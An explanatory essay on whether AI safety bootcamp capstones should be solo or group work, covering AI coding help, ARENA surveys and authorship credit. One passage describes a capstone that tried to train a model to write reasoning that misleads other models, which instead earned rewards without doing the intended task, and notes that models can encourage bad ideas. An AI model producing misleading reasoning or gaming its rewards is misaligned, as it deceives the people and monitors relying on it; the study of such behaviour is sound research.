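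The participants in that experiment were experienced staff who knew the business, and they worked on a one-day task rather than keeping a project going for four months. AI mainly improved the ideas they came up with, while human judgment remained useful for choosing among them, which research beginners find particularly hard. However, the experiment took place in mid-2024, according to AI Native Landscape, and current models are far more capable. The same summary reports that less experienced employees gained the most.

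More recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It rates models by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In METR's original results, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models have improved a lot at coding because a computer can check the answers automatically, and much of the coding for a first paper can be divided into tasks that can be checked this way.

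The models METR tested did worse when the task called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is a common first project in AI safety. A beginner could now get working code for one quite easily but still have no reliable way to tell whether it measures anything important.

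AI is probably speeding up research inside the leading companies as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this using internal evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. But Anthropic's researchers use these tools alongside expert colleagues, so the estimate doesn't show what a newcomer could do with AI alone.

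AI has therefore weakened the case for recruiting a teammate just to write code, but it has done less to replace a teammate's criticism. Models can find bugs and explain unfamiliar methods, but they can also encourage a bad idea. A teammate who has to spend the next month on an idea has a strong reason to question it. Still, METR's results suggest that models are improving quickly, so this difference may shrink.

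Software is less able than teammates to keep a researcher committed, because a researcher can ignore an AI agent's reminders without letting anyone down. Chris Leong, who led a 2025 AI Safety Camp project on using AI to give wise advice, wrote in support of the camp's next fundraiser that weekly meetings had kept him accountable, and that several times he had finished work he would otherwise have put off until the next day. AI could still make a solo project more pleasant. People at Procter & Gamble who used it reported more positive emotions than those who worked alone without it, though only over a single day.

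## Should a bootcamp capstone be done alone or in a group, and who gets the credit?

Working alone is less risky on a capstone than on a first paper. A capstone lasts about a week and instructors are nearby, so a participant can't lose months to a bad idea, one of the main dangers of a solo first paper. A capstone may also be the first research a participant can show to a fellowship or an employer, who will want to know which parts that person did. The choice depends on whether the program wants the project mainly to teach research or to show what one person can do.

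### How ARENA moves from pairs to projects

ARENA participants do the set exercises mostly through pair programming, in which two people take turns at the keyboard to write the same code. On a typical day, they attend a lecture at ten and then work in pairs until six, with teaching assistants available to help. Most exercises have a known answer, and participants can check their code with ready-made tests.

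ARENA participants spend about two minutes at the end of each day on a feedback form, and an algorithm uses their answers about pair programming to try to match them with the people they work with best. TARA, a part-time Australian course that used ARENA's material in 2025, instead gave participants a new partner every week so that they would meet more people. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that participants weren't always fully engaged in their pairs, and that some felt held back by a gap in skill. ARENA's matching may reduce that problem, but pair programming still divided opinion more than anything else in its eighth round, in May and June 2026. Many of the 26 participants called it the most valuable format for the material, while one suggestion was to do less of it and lengthen the lectures.

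In the last week, participants do a more open-ended project. ARENA encourages them to replicate a published paper, and perhaps extend it, but will support other well-scoped ideas. The week also includes careers talks and advice, so participants have less than five full days for research.

In its call for applicants, ARENA promises mentorship for the capstone but doesn't specify whether participants do it alone or together. Some have worked in pairs. *ARENA 6.0 Capstone* (Baroni and Baker, 2025) describes a joint project, and another pair replicated a method for eliciting hidden behaviors from language models. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, wrote in about 2023 that capstones were mainly meant to give people engineering skills and "experience working on group projects," rather than to produce impressive research.

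After the second round, in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall proposed in *ARENA 2.0* judging future capstones on teamwork as well as originality, depth of understanding, clear communication and good code. They also wanted to test independent research skill. A joint project can demonstrate both teamwork and independent skill only if the assessor knows what each member did. ARENA probably lets participants choose whether to work alone, though these examples can't show how many do.

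### What ARENA's surveys measure

Participants in ARENA's eighth round estimated that the material covered in its four weeks of exercises would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average to learn alone: 2.6 weeks for the basics of neural networks, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) and 1.3 for evaluations. By these estimates, they learned about 2.4 times as fast as they would have alone. The estimates exclude the capstone, so this comparison uses four weeks rather than the program's full five.

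It also compares the whole program with self-study, rather than comparing pairs with people working alone. In its fourth round, when the estimate was 10.2 weeks, ARENA explained that learning outside the program meant having no teaching assistants, lectures or pair programming.

TARA's figures have the same problem. Its 21 participants put their chance of finishing ARENA's curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, whereas 19 of them finished TARA. However, TARA covered less material than ARENA. It also took a deposit of A$150 from each participant and paid A$165 back to those who finished, so having a partner wasn't the only reason to keep going.

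ARENA participants thought they would have learned the evaluations material almost as fast alone. But they often complained that the evaluations week gave them too little feedback on whether they were on track, and some wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation good. Perhaps people can get through open-ended work quickly alone without knowing how well they have done it. That would be a problem in a capstone too, and a partner who is equally new to research may not solve it.

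ARENA also asks participants for their favorite part of the program and for the most valuable thing they gained:

| Round | Capstone was the favorite part | Project was the most valuable gain |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | 8 of 28 | 1 of 23 |
| ARENA 6.0, September 2025 | 5 of 27 | 3 of 26 |
| ARENA 7.0, early 2026 | 4 of 29 | 2 of 29 |
| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 3 of 26 (including careers sessions) | 0 of 26 |

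The last column probably understates what people learned from their projects, because it counts only those who valued the finished project. In the fifth round, four people named the ability to carry out a project quickly, which they may have learned during the capstone. After the second round, 12 of 15 respondents agreed that the capstone had given them a clearer idea of independent research and prepared them better for it. Some participants in the two most recent rounds wanted a longer capstone. None of these answers shows whether people who had partners learned more.

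### What happened when participants chose for themselves

In summer 2025, a bootcamp in Finland taught ARENA's curriculum remotely for five weeks and then brought its 12 participants together for a week of projects. The organizers set aside the last remote day for pitching ideas and forming groups. They advised people to team up, but only three pairs formed. Some participants said afterwards that working with others would probably have been nicer.

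The remote weeks may explain why so few teamed up. The organizers had offered to match people for pair programming, but participants paired up only a few times. They lived up to 16 time zones apart and studied at different speeds, and the program had few social activities early on. Most had also started thinking about a project well before the day for forming groups, so teaming up meant giving up their own idea to work with a near stranger. ARENA's participants have programmed together for weeks by that stage, so they should find it much easier to choose a partner.

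A program that wants joint projects could therefore have people work together earlier, or make pairs the default and let anyone opt out. Repeating the advice on the last day would probably help less. Some of the Finnish participants might still have been right to work alone, since their regrets don't show they would have learned more with a partner.

### How group size changes a one-week project

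Suppose a bootcamp has 12 participants, five days for projects and 30 hours of staff time for advice. It also gives each project 15 minutes at the end for a presentation and questions, as the Finnish bootcamp did.

| Arrangement | Projects | Working days per project | Staff help per project | Time for presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 12 | 5 | 2.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Pairs | 6 | 10 | 5 hours | 1.5 hours |
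| Groups of three | 4 | 15 | 7.5 hours | 1 hour |

Someone working alone might replicate one result from a paper. A pair could repeat it on a second model, and a group of three could also test a rival explanation. Each member of a group of three can hear all 7.5 hours of advice, three times as much as someone working alone, without the staff spending more time in total.

Some of the extra working days go to coordination. A daily one-hour meeting takes up an eighth of an eight-hour day. A group also can't shorten some steps, such as a two-day training run.

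Baroni and Baker's project shows that five days can be too short, even for two people. They tried to train a small language model to solve math problems while writing out reasoning that would lead other models to the wrong answer, but they fell short. The model earned rewards without doing what they wanted, useful rewards were rare, and neither of them had much experience with reinforcement learning. A third person might have helped with the debugging, but would still have had only five days. An experienced adviser might have suggested an easier goal on the first morning.

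The disadvantage of group projects is that outsiders learn less about each person. With 12 solo projects, they can judge 12 separate results. When a group of three produces something impressive, one member may have done nearly all of it. A capable member of a group that produces nothing may have little to show for the week. Staff can often tell who did what. They spend 2.5 hours with each person working alone but 7.5 hours with each group of three, so they may know a group member's work better than a solo participant's, if everyone in the group does some of the talking.

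### Who gets the credit

Machine-learning researchers usually list the person who did most of the work first and the senior researcher who supervised it last. Two people who did similar amounts can share first authorship, normally with an asterisk and a note that they contributed equally. But when a paper has three or more authors, people often shorten the citation to the first listed author and "et al.", which leaves out the second joint first author. A pair with no other co-authors avoids this, because people normally cite both names.

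Many capstones become a blog post or a code repository, where author order may mean little. A short contribution statement is more informative. In it, a team might state, for example, that one person wrote and ran the training code while the other designed the tests and analyzed the results. Many scientific journals use a standard list of 14 roles for these statements, including software, supervision and writing the first draft. However, authors write the statements themselves and may settle for vague wording to avoid an argument. It is easier to agree on roles at the start and correct the statement at the end. A mentor who watched the work can then confirm it in a reference.

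Fellowships and employers can also test applicants individually. ARENA used a coding test and interviews to choose among 571 applications for its eighth round. The Finnish bootcamp gave its 25 most promising applicants a half-hour interview and an hour-long coding test. Some employers try out candidates on real work, and McDougall mentions a work trial among the next steps of ARENA's first participants. An applicant who gets this far can explain a joint project in person. Authorship probably matters more at the first stage, when a reviewer may have only a few minutes for each application.

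Reviewers who have to guess at people's contributions may guess unfairly. In *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (2021), the economist Heather Sarsons and three co-authors studied tenure decisions in academic economics. Men were about as likely to get tenure whether they wrote papers alone or with others, but women were less likely to get it the more they co-authored, even after the researchers allowed for the quality of the papers. Two experiments also found gender bias in how people assigned credit for joint work.

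The size of that effect probably doesn't carry over to a one-week project. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, so a tenure committee can't tell from the order who did more, whereas the order on a machine-learning paper gives some indication. A tenure committee also judges years of publications, and a fellowship can ask an applicant what they did. But if a capstone lists two names with no explanation, the reader has to guess who did what, as with an economics paper. Women have an extra reason to ask for a contribution statement.

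### What a solo project proves when AI writes the code

A solo project used to be good evidence that its author could program. Now a coding agent may have written most of the code, so a single name shows only that no other person shared the work. The project may still be good evidence of judgment if the author chose a sensible question, noticed a suspicious result and knew which experiment to run next. An evaluator can check this by asking why the author rejected an obvious alternative, or what the author would have concluded if one result had been different. A written log of decisions is weaker evidence than these answers, because an AI system could have written it.

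Some programs restrict AI tools while they teach programming and allow them once participants start research. CAMBRIA, a three-week bootcamp in Massachusetts, used a shortened version of ARENA's curriculum. In *CAMBRIA's 1st Edition*, a participant reports using almost no AI during the exercises and being allowed unlimited use for the capstone. Writing code by hand gave the participant a greater sense of ownership. This arrangement lets staff see how people program before seeing how well they direct an AI system. But CAMBRIA's participants did the exercises in pairs, so an employer would still have to test a participant separately to find out whether they could code unaided.

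### Ways to combine group work with individual evidence

Some courses give each person a separate part of a shared project. *Capstone Project Expectations*, from the coding school Turing, says that students will work in teams for four weeks but staff will assess them individually. In a research course at Stanford, group members read related papers individually before writing a joint review. Another Stanford course grades three milestones in its group project, and students complete the first individually.

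A bootcamp could do this on a smaller scale. In a project like Baroni and Baker's, one person could lead the training of the model and the other could lead the testing of whether its reasoning misled the judges. The second person could build the test and check it on handwritten examples while the model was still training. If the training failed, the pair would still have a working test with a clear author. This works less well when one part can't start until the other is finished, which is a serious risk in a five-day project.

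A bootcamp could also have everyone do one project alone and one with others. ARENA's eighth round included both a hackathon and a capstone, and participants valued having two chances to run a self-contained project. The program could ask them to do one of these alone. A longer project phase would make solo work more practical. The course that accompanies an AI safety textbook gives participants four weeks for their projects, and AI Safety Book's *Featured Projects* credits each project it highlights to a single person.

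*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* would go much further and replace the exercises with research. Its author, a research manager at MATS who has also been a teaching assistant at ARENA, argues that the exercises leave out the hardest parts of research. The exercises have clear answers and ready-made tests, while researchers have to design experiments and make decisions under uncertainty. Under the proposal, applicants would learn much of the current material beforehand and pass a test on it. After an optional week on research tools and skills such as resolving conflicts, they would do four one-week projects. The first three would cover interpretability, evaluations and training models, and the last would be on software engineering or a topic of their choice. Participants from programs such as MATS could serve as mentors for a week at a time.

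James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, replied that week-long research sprints would be useful as a separate program but not as a replacement. He agreed that four weeks of sprints would probably be more effective for people who already knew the material, but thought few would qualify because people generally struggle to work through it on their own. He also expected beginners to need more staff help during research than during exercises, and noted that many other programs already offer research. Another commenter predicted that participants would need projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals, or they would spend the week feeling lost.

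A former participant who had since completed MATS was more sympathetic. They thought that solving ARENA's exercises had done little for their research, and that coding agents could now handle many of the details. The confidence and relationships they gained from the program had helped them more. They thought sprints would also teach people to form a team quickly and find a good question together.

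Four sprints would also provide better evidence about individuals than one capstone. Someone could work with a different partner in each of three sprints and do the fourth alone. If all four projects went well, luck or a strong partner would be a less likely explanation. The solo week would take the most time to supervise, though, since 12 people working alone would need twice as many advice sessions as six pairs.
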